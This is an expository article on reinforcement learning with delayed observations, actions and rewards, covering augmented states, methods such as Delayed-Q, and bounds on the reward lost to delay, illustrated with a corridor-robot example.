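# Delayed Markov decision processes and acting on stale feedback

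## Markov decision processes and the kinds of delay

A delayed Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which observations, actions or rewards are delayed by some number of time steps. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard model assumes that the agent sees its situation, its action takes effect and the reward arrives without delay, as *Tree Search-Based Policy Optimization under Stochastic Execution Delay* (2024) explains. Few physical systems work like that. In *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback*, Walsh, Nouri and colleagues (2007) gave the examples of the long signal time between Earth and a Mars rover, sensor readings delayed by networks, and image processing, which takes time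 even on a single machine. They traced research on the problem back more than thirty years.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a wall at each end and a charging dock in cell 4. The robot's current cell is the *state*. At every time step the robot picks an *action*: left, right or stay. Staying always works, but the wheels sometimes slip, so a move left or right succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. These numbers are the *transition probabilities*, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is 1 for every step that the robot begins on the dock and 0 otherwise.

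The corridor is an MDP because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action taken, which is called the Markov property. How the robot reached cell 3 does not affect what happens next, so the robot needs no memory. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best one here is "right in cells 1 to 3, stay in cell 4, left in cell 5". Every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a memoryless optimal policy like this one, and Walsh and colleagues note that standard methods find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

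The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. If the process never ends, that total may be infinite, so the usual remedy is *discounting*, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that stays on the dock forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From cell 3 it earns nothing now and reaches the dock with probability 0.9, so $V(3) = 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times V(3))$, or about 8.9.

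The other way to keep the total finite is to cut time into *episodes* of $H$ steps and put the agent back at a starting state after each. This is the usual setting for the theory of learning, where the agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to find them out. *Regret* measures what that ignorance costs. If the agent uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret after $K$ episodes is

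$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^{*}(s_1^k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \right),$$

where $s_1^k$ is the starting state of episode $k$ and $V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy. In ten-step episodes that start in cell 2, the best policy earns about 7.8 on average. A beginner that turns left and never comes back adds 7.8 to its regret in that episode.

When observations are delayed, regret needs a different benchmark. *Minimax Optimal Strategy for Delayed Observations in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Jamieson, 2026) compares the learner with the best policy available under the same delay. An agent with old information generally cannot match one with fresh information, however much it learns. Regret defined this way excludes that loss and measures only what the agent loses because it is still learning.

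### What goes wrong when the position arrives two steps late

Now suppose the robot learns its position two steps late. At time $t$ it observes $o_t = s_{t-2}$ and must choose an action before it has observed its current cell. The notation is from Alves Neto (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*.

Suppose the latest observation is "cell 2". If the robot's last two actions were both "right", it is now on the dock with probability 0.81, in cell 3 with probability 0.18 and still in cell 2 with probability 0.01. It should stay, because staying puts it on the dock at the next step with probability 0.81, while another "right" gives only 0.24. But if its last two actions were both "stay", it is certainly in cell 2 and should go right. The correct action differs even though the observation is the same, so no rule that uses only the last observed cell can be right in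 both cases.

The corridor is still Markovian, but the process the robot experiences is not, because the next observation now depends on actions it sent earlier. The robot therefore needs the augmented state, which combines the last observed state with the pending actions, those already chosen whose results it has not yet seen. The problem is closely related to the partially observable MDP, the general model for agents that get only clues about the state. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent with delayed observations eventually learns the past states exactly, whereas under partial observability it usually never does.

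Ignoring the delay can lead to poor performance. Without wheel slip, a robot that starts in cell 2 and applies the old memoryless rule to the last cell it observed drives over the dock to the end wall, because its observations still show it on the way. By the time it observes itself on the dock, it is at the wall, where it stays for a step. Three observations of cell 5 then send it left three times, back over the dock to cell 2, and the loop repeats. Each loop takes nine steps, and the robot spends only two of them on the dock. A robot that kept track of its pending actions would have parked permanently at step 3. Alves Neto's survey lists this sort of oscillation, along with slow convergence and unsafe exploration, among the frequent results of naive training in delayed environments. However, Walsh and colleagues observe that a memoryless rule can do reasonably well in some environments,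 especially when the delay is short relative to how much the state changes.

### What can arrive late

Four different things can lag, and the literature is not careful about keeping their names apart. For a delay of two, the corridor robot's position at step 10 looks like this ("the learner" is whatever algorithm updates the policy):

| Kind of delay | Cell the robot sees at step 10 | Action that moves it at step 10 | Newest reward the learner has |
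|---|---|---|---|
| None | that of step 10 | chosen at step 10 | that of step 10 |
| Observation delay | that of step 8 | chosen at step 10 | usually that of step 8 |
| Execution delay | that of step 10 | chosen at step 8 | that of step 10 |
| Reward delay | that of step 10 | chosen at step 10 | that of step 8 |
| Late learning data | that of step 10 | chosen at step 10 | from an earlier episode |

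**Observation delay** is the case worked through above. *Revisiting State Augmentation methods for Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Delays* (Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar, 2021) gives the example of a COVID-19 swab test. The decision to isolate depends on a result that often comes a day or two after the sample, and the patient's condition has changed by then.

**Execution delay** means that the agent sees the current state but its action takes effect $d$ steps later, so the next state follows $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_{t-d})$. Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, split a driver's reaction time into perceiving the event, which is observation delay, and carrying out the response, which is execution delay. In the corridor, a robot that sees itself in cell 2 with two "right" commands still pending should not send a third. Derman, Dalal and Mannor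 (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, prove that a fixed rule from current state to action is in general suboptimal under execution delay too, even though the agent sees the current state. For constant delays, the two kinds are equivalent from the agent's point of view.

Liotet's thesis notes that an execution delay may include the time the agent takes to choose an action. If choosing takes longer than one time step, a new state arrives before the agent has finished choosing its previous action, so its list of pending actions is missing an entry. The thesis assumes that choosing never takes this long.

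With **reward delay**, rewards arrive late, but states and actions are not delayed. For example, a recommendation system suggests a product, and the purchase that shows the suggestion was good follows days later. The agent has to match each reward to the step that earned it. This is simple if rewards carry time stamps, and Liotet concludes that the delay then slows learning but has little effect on the final policy.

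Reward delay also interacts with observation delay. If the robot sees its cell two steps late but receives its reward immediately, it can infer from a reward of 1 that it is on the dock now. Liotet and colleagues therefore delay the reward by as long as the state, so that the robot can't use it to learn about its current state early. That is why the table includes the word "usually".

With **late learning data**, the agent sees its current state at every step, but the learner receives data about past episodes late. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) describes a robot with little computing power that carries out a policy while another computer does the heavy calculation and receives the robot's data late. In the paper's model, the record of episode $k$ reaches the learner only at the end of episode $k + d^k$. The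 robot's policy may be worse than it could be, because the learner has not yet received the data that would improve it. In the milder version, only the rewards are late, and the record of states and actions arrives on time.

Both problems are called "delayed feedback". Walsh and colleagues use the term in their title for observation delay, and Lancewicki and colleagues use it in theirs for late learning data. Results for one problem do not carry over to the other. Lancewicki and colleagues stress that planning with late observations is computationally hard, exponentially so in the delay, while late data cause no such difficulty. They also measure regret against the best fixed policy that sees the current state, since the robot can carry out such a policy, whereas Lee and Jamieson measure it against the best policy under the delay.

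### Constant or random, known or unknown

Most work on observation and execution delay assumes a constant delay. In the studies that Liotet reviews, delays range from one step in simulated driving to 63 steps in fluid flow control. A constant is often a fair approximation, but not for a flying robot that exchanges observations and commands over WiFi. *Delayed Observation Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (Varakantham and Marecki, 2012) gives a small example of a random delay, which is zero steps with probability 0.5, one step with probability 0.3, and two steps with probability 0.2. The average is 0.7 steps, which is not one of the possible delays. Real delays can vary widely. In data that Nath and colleagues cite from 139 patients in the Swiss canton of Basel-Landschaft, the time from first symptoms to a confirmed case averaged 5.6 days, with a standard deviation of 4.2 days.

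The delay may also depend on the agent's actions, for instance when a robot moves away from its transmitter. In 2023, Liotet knew of no reinforcement-learning work on such delays. Lee and Jamieson's model now lets the timing of the next observation depend on the state and the action, up to a fixed maximum $D_{\max}$.

Problems also differ in what the agent knows about the delay. Walsh and colleagues tell it the number of steps at the start. Lee and Jamieson also treat an agent that must learn how likely each delay is and sees the true timings after each episode. The hardest case is *anonymous* delay, where observations come without time stamps, so the agent cannot tell which of the states it has received is the most recent or which of its actions is taking effect now. Liotet found no reinforcement-learning work on anonymous observation or execution delays, but *Prediction for Control Delay*,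 by Saito, Narisawa and Shinohara, comes close. It reports that a simple algorithm that uses the accuracy of its state predictions worked as efficiently as a learner that knew the true delay. This is plausible, because a robot in the corridor that assumes the wrong delay will match its moves to the wrong actions, and its predictions will keep failing.

### Late reward and sparse reward

In reinforcement learning, "delayed reward" can also mean a *sparse* reward, one that is zero almost everywhere. For example, it is easier to tell who won a chess game than what a single move was worth, so designers commonly give a reward of 0 or 1 at the end of the game and nothing before. The agent receives this reward as soon as it earns it by winning, so the model is an ordinary MDP. The problem is hard because the agent has to find a winning line and then work out which of forty moves deserved the credit.

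A late reward is one that the agent earns at an identifiable step and receives at a later step. If the corridor robot reaches the dock at step 5 but receives the reward at step 8, a learner that ignores the delay will credit the reward to whatever the robot did at step 8.

The line between sparse and delayed rewards depends on how the designer defines the reward. Liotet remarks that a sparse reward can be treated as a special case of a delayed one, in which each step earns a share and the environment delivers the total at the end. Traffic lights are an awkward example because each change of a light presumably does some good or harm, but the only available measure is the average travel time once the run is over. The description seems strained for chess, since nobody has defined each move's share.

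### Pausing until the information arrives

Walsh and colleagues define a "wait agent" that handles delay by repeating a do-nothing action until all its pending actions are do-nothings. The last observed state must then be the current one, and the agent takes the action that would be best without any delay.

This works in the corridor because "stay" leaves the robot where it is, but it is slow. With a delay of two, the robot can move only on every third step, and starting from cell 2 (without wheel slip) it reaches the dock at step 5 instead of step 3. In general, each real move takes $d + 1$ steps, and Walsh and colleagues expect the resulting policy to be suboptimal in most environments that permit waiting. Varakantham and Marecki treat waiting as one option among several, which the agent must weigh against acting before the observation arrives.

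Some environments do not change while the agent chooses an action. In Go, the board stays the same while a player thinks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, took more than 30 seconds over its first move and lost only time on its clock. A simulator can likewise freeze an Atari game while the program picks an action. Liotet relays the objection that the program then has no delay while a human player is some 15 images behind, since the games show about 60 images a second and human reactions take around 250 milliseconds. A policy trained without delay may also do worse on a real machine, which will not freeze while the policy picks an action.

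In other problems, no waiting action is harmless. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the car is rarely at a standstill, and it rolls if the agent does nothing. Waiting is worse in the COVID-19 case, because a person who waits for a confirmed result before isolating may infect others. Nath and colleagues add an average incubation period of 5.3 days to the 5.6 days from symptoms to confirmation, which gives 10.9 days between infection and a confirmed result. They argue for acting on early symptoms and recent contacts instead.

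## Restoring the Markov property with an augmented state

When the observation delay is a constant $d$, the augmented state at time $t$ is

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\ a_{t-d},\ a_{t-d+1},\ \ldots,\ a_{t-1}).$$

The augmented state $x_t$ consists of the last observed state and the $d$ pending actions, oldest first. An agent that treats $x_t$ as its state faces an ordinary MDP without delay, so every standard method for MDPs applies, but this MDP has many more states than the original.

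### How the augmented state changes

Suppose the agent now chooses $a_t$. One step later it observes $s_{t-d+1}$, the result of the oldest pending action. That action leaves the list and $a_t$ joins at the end, so only the arriving state is random. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, give a transition rule that amounts to

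$$\tilde P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) = P(s_{t-d+1} \mid s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})$$

if the list has shifted in this way, and zero otherwise. The new action has no influence on the state that arrives next. Its own result is $s_{t+1}$, which the agent observes at time $t+d+1$.

The *belief* $b(s \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the unseen current state is $s$, given the augmented state. To compute it, start from the last observed state and apply the transition probabilities of the pending actions one after another. For $d = 2$ this gives

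$$b(s_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{s_{t-1}} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, P(s_{t-1} \mid s_{t-2}, a_{t-2}),$$

and each further step of delay adds one more sum. The reward in the new MDP is the average of the original reward under the belief, $\tilde r(x_t, a_t) = \sum_s b(s \mid x_t)\, r(s, a_t)$.

In the corridor example, the robot's dock is in cell 4, observations arrive two steps late, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot starts in cell 1 at step 0. The first observation arrives at step 2, so something other than the policy has to supply the first two actions. Liotet draws them at random in his experiments, and here both happen to be "right". The wheels slip on the first move but not afterwards.

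| Step | Augmented state | Belief about the current cell | Action chosen | True cell (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, right, right) | cell 3: 0.81, cell 2: 0.18, cell 1: 0.01 | right | 2 |
| 3 | (1, right, right) | cell 3: 0.81, cell 2: 0.18, cell 1: 0.01 | right | 3 |
| 4 | (2, right, right) | cell 4: 0.81, cell 3: 0.18, cell 2: 0.01 | stay | 4 |
| 5 | (3, right, stay) | cell 4: 0.90, cell 3: 0.10 | stay | 4 |

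At step 3 the robot observes cell 1 again and learns of the slip. Its augmented state and best action are the same as before. At step 4 it is most likely on the dock, so the expected reward is 0.81 and it chooses to stay. The next augmented state is (3, right, stay) with probability 0.9 and (2, right, stay) with probability 0.1. At step 6 it will observe cell 4 with two "stay" actions pending, so it will no longer be uncertain.

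### Why nothing older helps

At time $t$, the agent can discard its record of states and actions from before time $t-d$. The next state to arrive, $s_{t-d+1}$, results from applying $a_{t-d}$ in $s_{t-d}$, and by the Markov property of the original process, nothing earlier matters once those two are known. The other pending actions add no information about $s_{t-d+1}$, because the agent chose the last of them at time $t-1$, when the newest state it had observed was $s_{t-d-1}$. They can only reflect states older than $s_{t-d}$, which are already irrelevant.

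Likewise, given $s_{t-d+1}$, the next state depends only on $s_{t-d+1}$ and $a_{t-d+1}$, and so on up to $s_t$. The belief about $s_t$ is therefore a function of $x_t$ alone. Since the expected reward and the next augmented state depend only on $x_t$ and $a_t$, the augmented process is an MDP, and it has an optimal policy that depends only on $x_t$.

This result concerns what an optimal agent needs, but an agent that is still learning may benefit from extra inputs. Liotet mentions experiments by Xiao and colleagues (2020) in which theoretically redundant inputs led to higher rewards, perhaps because they made the problem easier to learn.

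The argument also assumes that the agent never receives a reward before it observes the state that produced it. If the robot had the reward from step 4 at step 5, it should stay after a reward of 1 and go right after a reward of 0. Its augmented state, (3, right, stay), is the same in both cases, so it would no longer be enough to choose the right action. An agent that gets its rewards early should use them, but its problem is then a partially observable MDP in which rewards give information about states it hasn't yet observed.

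### Observation and execution delays add up

Researchers first treated observation delay and execution delay separately. Liotet traces the augmented state back to Brooks and Leondes (1972), who studied a one-step observation delay. He credits Bertsekas (1987) with reducing the execution-delay problem to an MDP, and Altman and Nain (1992) with doing the same for observation delay. *Control in Stochastic Environment with Delays* (Yao, Florescu and Lee, 2024) lists Bander and White (1999) among those who modelled delay as a special case of partial observability. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) then showed that constant observation and execution delays are the same problem.

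Under observation delay, the agent sees $s_{t-d}$ and acts on $s_t$. Under execution delay, it sees $s_t$ and its new action will act on $s_{t+d}$. Either way, it has to choose an action for a state $d$ steps beyond the newest one it has seen, and it knows every action in between, so the same calculation gives the belief. If the observation delay is $d_o$ and the execution delay is $d_a$, the gap is $d_o + d_a$ steps. The augmented state that Nath and colleagues give for this case is

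$$(s_{t-d_o},\ a_{t-d_o-d_a},\ \ldots,\ a_{t-1}).$$

A corridor robot with one step of each delay must solve the same decision problem as one that observes its position two steps late.

The proof by Nath and colleagues relies on a change in the accounting. Instead of the expected reward for the unseen current state, credit the agent with the reward for the state it has just observed, $r(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})$. The new total is

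$$\tilde V(x_t) = (\text{expected reward from the pending actions}) + \gamma^d\, V(x_t),$$

where $V$ is the old total. The agent can no longer change its pending actions, so the first term is the same for every policy, and whatever maximises one total maximises the other. The new accounting also spares the agent the belief calculation, which takes on the order of $d|S|^2$ operations. In a test on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing up to a given height, the algorithm that Nath and colleagues developed reached similar rewards under both kinds of delay.

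The two kinds have the same best policy, but their scores may differ because the agent has no control during the first $d$ steps. Liotet gives the example of a vehicle whose reward is its speed and whose only action is to accelerate. With a delay, the vehicle has already gained speed by the time its agent takes over, so it scores higher than a vehicle without delay. Comparisons across delays can therefore mislead unless all agents start in comparable conditions.

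### How fast the number of states grows

The last observed state can take $|S|$ values and each of the $d$ pending actions can take $|A|$, so there are $|S||A|^d$ augmented states. The corridor robot has 5 × 3² = 45. A problem with 100 states and 4 actions has 102,400 at $d = 5$ and about 105 million at $d = 10$.

Derman and colleagues worked out what this does to policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They prove that it finds the optimal policy of the augmented MDP within

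$$|S||A|^d\,(|A|-1)\left\lceil \frac{\log(1/(1-\gamma))}{\log(1/\gamma)} \right\rceil$$

rounds. They also state a lower bound of order $|S||A|^d$. Its proof uses a chain of states in which policy iteration corrects only one state per round. The chain is an ordinary MDP without delay, so the bound seems to show how slow the method can be on a problem of that size, rather than that delayed problems are ever this slow. The growth was real enough in their maze experiments, though. The number of training episodes that a table-based learner needed to reach a fixed score rose exponentially with the delay, and beyond a delay of 15 its table no longer fitted in memory.

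A neural network doesn't need a table. Nath and colleagues feed it the last observed state together with the list of pending actions, so the size of the input is $|S| + d|A|$, which grows only linearly. In a maze of 7 by 11 cells, their table-based learner did well at short delays and poorly at long ones, while the network stayed close to the optimum up to the longest delay they tried, ten steps. The number of distinct situations is as large as before, and the network has to generalise across them. (How much data this takes is a separate matter, since the agent knows in advance how the list will shift.)

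### Acting on the last observation alone

The least computationally demanding way to avoid the growth is to ignore the pending actions when choosing an action and use the delay only to correct the learning updates. Schuitema and colleagues (2010) did this with dSARSA, which Liotet describes. It modifies SARSA, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and updates it at every step. In a delayed problem, ordinary SARSA would credit the reward that arrives at time $t$ to the pair $(s_{t-d}, a_t)$. dSARSA instead credits it to $(s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})$, which pairs the state with the action the agent took there. For example, when the corridor robot observes cell 3 at step 5, dSARSA updates "right in cell 3", which is what the robot did there, whereas SARSA would update "stay in cell 3".

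The table keeps its original size whatever the delay, but the agent can't distinguish situations that differ only in their pending actions. Nath and colleagues found that the method still did relatively well in their maze when delays were short. Liotet reports an experiment with a delay of a fraction of a step, where dSARSA learned to reach the goal faster than SARSA, even when SARSA had the full augmented state. Evidently, an agent with less information can perform better for a while if it has less to learn.

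### Rules that change over time

Derman and colleagues ask whether an agent under execution delay can ignore the pending actions without loss. They show that a fixed rule from current state to action is not enough, but claim that a rule that depends only on the current state and the time step is.

Derman and colleagues construct the rule from any given policy, however much history that policy uses. At each time and in each state, the rule chooses each action as often as the policy does, averaged over all the histories that lead to that state. They argue that each state-action pair then occurs equally often under the rule and the policy, and that a deterministic rule can do as well as a randomised one. This kind of argument is standard for MDPs without delay, where it works because the reward depends on exactly the state and the action chosen in it.

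Under execution delay, the reward depends on the action and on the state when the action takes effect $d$ steps later. That state depends on the pending actions, but the new rule does not use them. For example, suppose a lamp is red or green and an agent names a colour at each step, with an execution delay of one. The agent earns 1 if the colour it named matches the lamp when the action takes effect. At step 1 the lamp is red or green with equal probability. At step 2 it keeps that colour with probability 0.9. At step 3 it takes the colour named by the action that took effect at step 2.

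Over the rewards of steps 2 and 3, an agent with a memory averages a total of 1.9. It names the colour it sees at step 1, which earns 0.9 on average, and repeats its pending action at step 2, which always earns 1. An agent that has only the lamp and the clock doesn't know at step 2 what it chose at step 1. If it guesses from the lamp, it is right nine times out of ten, for an average total of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. If it always says "red" at step 1, it has nothing to remember, but its average total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. No rule that uses only the lamp and the clock beats 1.8, and the one that copies the action frequencies of the agent with a memory averages only 1.72.

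As stated, the result looks too strong for environments that involve chance. It holds when the environment is deterministic and the agent always starts in the same way. The pending actions at a given time are then the same in every run, so a clock can replace the list of pending actions.

Delayed-Q, Derman and colleagues' algorithm, avoids the problem because it uses the pending actions. It runs a learned one-step model through them to predict the state in which the new action will take effect, then picks the action that would be best in that state if there were no delay. They classify this as a time-varying rule because the list of pending actions changes over time. They compared Delayed-Q with a learner that ignores the delay and one that uses the augmented state, on mazes, two balancing and swinging tasks, noisy versions of these, and eight Atari games, with delays of up to 25 steps. Delayed-Q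 had the highest average reward in 39 of 42 experiments. In noisy Acrobot, it did better at a delay of 25 than the other two at a delay of 2.

Some of this lead comes from favourable conditions. For the Atari games, Derman and colleagues used the game simulator to make the predictions, because learning to predict game images was too hard. In the pole-balancing task, where random first moves topple the pole in about ten steps, they filled every learner's initial list with good moves from an agent trained without delay. They also estimate that replacing the learned model with a perfect one would raise the reward on this task by 20 to 30 percent.

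Later comparisons were less one-sided. Nath and colleagues found that their own network with the augmented state did better than Delayed-Q in pole balancing and Mountain Car, and about equally well in Acrobot with much less computing time. Yao and colleagues compared the two approaches while testing a third of their own. The augmented state did better in all settings of a task where a storm pushes a car about on a narrow road through a swamp, while Delayed-Q did consistently better in two navigation tasks, Frozen Lake and Puddle World. These results fit the weaknesses of each approach. Delayed-Q reduces the belief to a single predicted state, which is dangerous when the car may be on either side of the road. The augmented state preserves the whole belief, but a learner limited to 100,000 steps, as here, may not visit all the augmented states in a larger task.

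### Merging augmented states

Many augmented states differ in ways that don't matter. If the corridor robot never slipped, then (2, right, right), (3, right, stay) and (4, stay, stay) would all mean that it is on the dock now. Lee and colleagues call two augmented states belief-equivalent if they lead to the same belief, and their method, delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning, merges them. (A homomorphism is a mapping from one MDP to a smaller one that preserves rewards and transition probabilities.)

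In a deterministic environment, every belief is a single state, so merging leaves at most $|S|$ states, whatever the delay. This reduces the earlier 105 million augmented states to 100 or fewer. Lee and colleagues prove that the best policy for the merged problem is also optimal for the delayed one.

With randomness, equal beliefs are rare, and merging states that share one may lose information. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels slip again, and compare (2, right, stay) with (2, stay, right). In both, the robot is in cell 3 with probability 0.9 and in cell 2 with probability 0.1. In (2, right, stay), the next observation will show whether the move succeeded, while in (2, stay, right) it will only confirm that the robot was in cell 2 before the move, so the robot learns the outcome one step later. A policy that treats both states alike can't account for this difference.

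For random environments, Lee and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation, which merges augmented states whose beliefs differ by at most some $\varepsilon$. The loss in value is then at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(C_1 + \frac{\gamma\,\xi}{2(1-\gamma)}\,C_2\right),$$

where $C_1$ is the largest error that merging introduces into the rewards, $C_2$ is the largest error in the transition probabilities (summed over the possible next states), and $\xi$ is the range of the rewards. A small $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee a small $C_2$. The two corridor states above have identical beliefs, yet merging them makes $C_2$ at least 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound then permits a loss of 90, although the robot can never collect more than 10. The guarantee is informative only if merged states also have similar futures.

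For continuous problems such as simulated walking, finding the equivalent states is generally intractable. The practical version of the method instead uses the original undelayed MDP as the merged one, which is exact only if the environment is deterministic. It matches the late observations with the actions that produced them, trains an undelayed policy on the result, and trains the acting policy to agree with it. The acting policy still takes the full augmented state as input, so merging makes learning easier but does not shorten that input.

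Lee and colleagues tested this version on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. At a delay of 20 steps, it had the highest average return on all six. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it scored 4,089, while a standard algorithm scored 111 when applied directly to the augmented state and 8,608 without delay. This version builds on BPQL, an earlier method for augmented states, so its lead over BPQL is the fairest measure of what merging adds. On HalfCheetah, that lead was negligible at a delay of 5 steps (5,226 against 5,216) and large at a delay of 20 (4,089 against 2,861).

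They also added random noise to the actions in five of the tasks, at a delay of 10. When the noise had a standard deviation of 10 percent of the largest possible action, the method kept between 65 and 84 percent of its noise-free score, and BPQL kept between 69 and 89 percent. The shortcut thus works under moderate randomness about as well as BPQL, which doesn't rely on it. Lee and colleagues leave open how well the shortcut would work under stronger randomness. Their framework also assumes a fixed delay.

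## What delay costs an agent that already knows the environment

Delay can hurt an agent even if it knows every transition probability and reward. The agent can lose reward because it must act without seeing the current state, and its best policy can be harder to compute. Planning can be trivial even when the agent loses a lot of reward to delay, and very hard even when it loses none.

### Guessing a state that keeps flipping

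A two-state example from Derman and colleagues isolates the reward lost to delay. The state flips with probability $p$ at each step, whatever the agent does, and the agent earns 1 for naming the current state correctly. Without delay, it earns 1 at every step.

With a delay of $d$, the agent knows only the state of $d$ steps ago. Let $q_d$ be the probability that the current state is the same as that one. After one more step the two match if they matched before and the state did not flip, or if they differed and it did:

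$$q_{d+1} = (1-p)\,q_d + p\,(1-q_d).$$

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives $q_{d+1} - \tfrac12 = (1-2p)(q_d - \tfrac12)$. Since $q_0 = 1$, it follows that $q_d = (1+(1-2p)^d)/2$. The agent should name the old state when $q_d$ is above ½ and the other state when it is below, so its best guess is right with probability

$$\frac{1+|1-2p|^d}{2}.$$

| Delay | $p = 0.01$, best guess | $p = 0.1$, best guess | $p = 0.9$, best guess | $p = 0.9$, naming the old state |
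|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Each step of delay multiplies the agent's advantage over a coin toss by $|1-2p|$. The advantage halves about every three steps at $p = 0.1$ and about every 34 at $p = 0.01$. Ten steps of delay at $p = 0.01$ therefore reduce it about as much as one step at $p = 0.1$, because the environment becomes unpredictable more slowly.

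A state that changes often can still be predictable. At $p = 0.9$ the state flips on almost every step, so an agent that expects the flip is right 90 percent of the time at a delay of one. An agent that treats the old state as current is right only 10 percent of the time. Its accuracy rises to 82 percent at a delay of two, because the state usually flips twice and returns to its old value.

With discounting, the best total is $(1+|1-2p|^d)/(2(1-\gamma))$, which Derman and colleagues derive for $p$ of at least ½. It falls from $1/(1-\gamma)$ towards half of that as the delay grows or as $p$ approaches ½. The agent keeps half only because a blind guess between two states is right half the time. With 100 equally likely states, a blind guess would be right once in 100 steps on average.

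Derman and colleagues also cite simulations of this example as evidence that fixed rules from state to action are suboptimal under delay. That is true in general, but this example should not be able to show it, because the guesses don't affect the state. Only the newest observation helps, so a fixed rule does as well as any other.

### When old information is good enough

In a deterministic environment, an agent that knows its starting state can work out its current state from its actions since then, so it can act as an undelayed agent would. It loses reward only because it does not control the first $d$ steps, and over a long run that loss is negligible unless the early actions do lasting damage.

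Liotet and colleagues filled these steps with random actions in simulated locomotion tasks. In HalfCheetah, the random actions left the body head-down, and the agent had to get it back on its feet before it could run. In Swimmer, the delayed agent scored slightly higher than the undelayed expert it had learned from, perhaps because the random actions gave it some initial speed.

An agent that knows the environment can still lose reward to delay if it doesn't know the starting state. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023) construct an environment with two possible starting states in which the state stays the same until step $d+1$. The agent can earn a reward only at that step, by choosing the action that matches the state. With a delay of $d$ it learns the starting state just in time and loses nothing, but with a delay of $d+1$ it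 has to guess and loses half of the reward on average. Nothing random happens between the start and the reward, so the whole loss comes from not knowing the starting state. This seems to be a simple explanation for the effect of a single extra step, which Chen and colleagues call "mysterious".

When transitions are random, the agent's belief about the current state spreads over several states, and it usually spreads further as the delay grows. This reduces reward only if those states call for different actions. The corridor robot, for example, should go right whether it is in cell 1 or cell 2. The loss can also be temporary. The corridor robot may waste some steps on its way to the dock, but "stay" never fails, so once its observations confirm that it is parked, it collects as much reward per step as a robot without delay. In the two-state example, new uncertainty arises at every step and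 the loss never stops.

### Bounds on the lost reward

Chen and colleagues bound the gap between the best undelayed and the best delayed policy for any environment with finitely many states and actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards of at most 1. Delays may be random, but observations must arrive in order, at most one per step. Their bound is

$$\text{gap} \le \sum_{h=1}^{H}\left[\sum_x m_h(x)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(x)}\big[\max_a r_h(s,a)\big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(x)}\big[r_h(s,a)\big]\Big)+2\,\mathrm{TV}_h\right].$$

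Here $x$ is an augmented state and $b(x)$ is its belief. The difference in the large brackets compares an agent that may pick the best action for each possible state with one that must pick a single action for all of them. The weight $m_h(x)$ is the smaller of the two policies' probabilities of reaching $x$ at step $h$. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}_h$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' distributions over augmented states. Both terms are zero when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is known.

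The bound can be loose. In the two-state example with $p = 0.1$ and a delay of one, the real loss is 0.10 per step, but the bound is 0.29 (0.09 from the rewards and 0.20 from the distance). The augmented state includes past guesses, and the two agents guess differently, so the bound includes that difference even though guesses don't affect the environment's state.

Chen and colleagues also measured the gap on a line of 20 states, where only the two middle states carry a reward. One action moves the agent towards the middle with probability 0.99 in one version and 0.8 in a noisier one. The other four actions mostly move it away. At the longest delay, they report a gap of 0.21 in the first version and 0.33 in the noisier one, and they take this as support for the theory. But as they describe the task, the same action is best in every state. An agent that never observed anything could repeat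 this action and match the undelayed optimum, so the true gap should be zero at any delay. The reported gaps probably come from something else, perhaps the random actions the agent takes in the first steps.

The analysis by Liotet and colleagues applies to smooth environments with a constant, known delay. Smooth means that a small change in the state or action changes the rewards and transition probabilities only in proportion. They take an undelayed expert policy and a delayed agent that acts as if it drew a state at random from its belief and copied what the expert would do there. The delayed agent's loss, relative to the expert's average value over the belief, is at most

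$$\frac{L_Q L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\,\sigma,$$

where $L_\pi$ limits how sharply the expert's behaviour changes with the state and $L_Q$ limits how sharply the expected total reward changes with the action. The last factor, $\sigma$, is the average distance between two states drawn independently from the belief. If the expert is optimal, the best delayed policy loses no more than this either.

In the two-state example, this bound is exact for the agent that copies the expert. With $p = 0.1$ and a delay of one, the bound and the agent's loss are both 0.18 per step. An agent that makes the best guess loses only 0.10, so drawing a state from the belief is a poor way to use the belief here.

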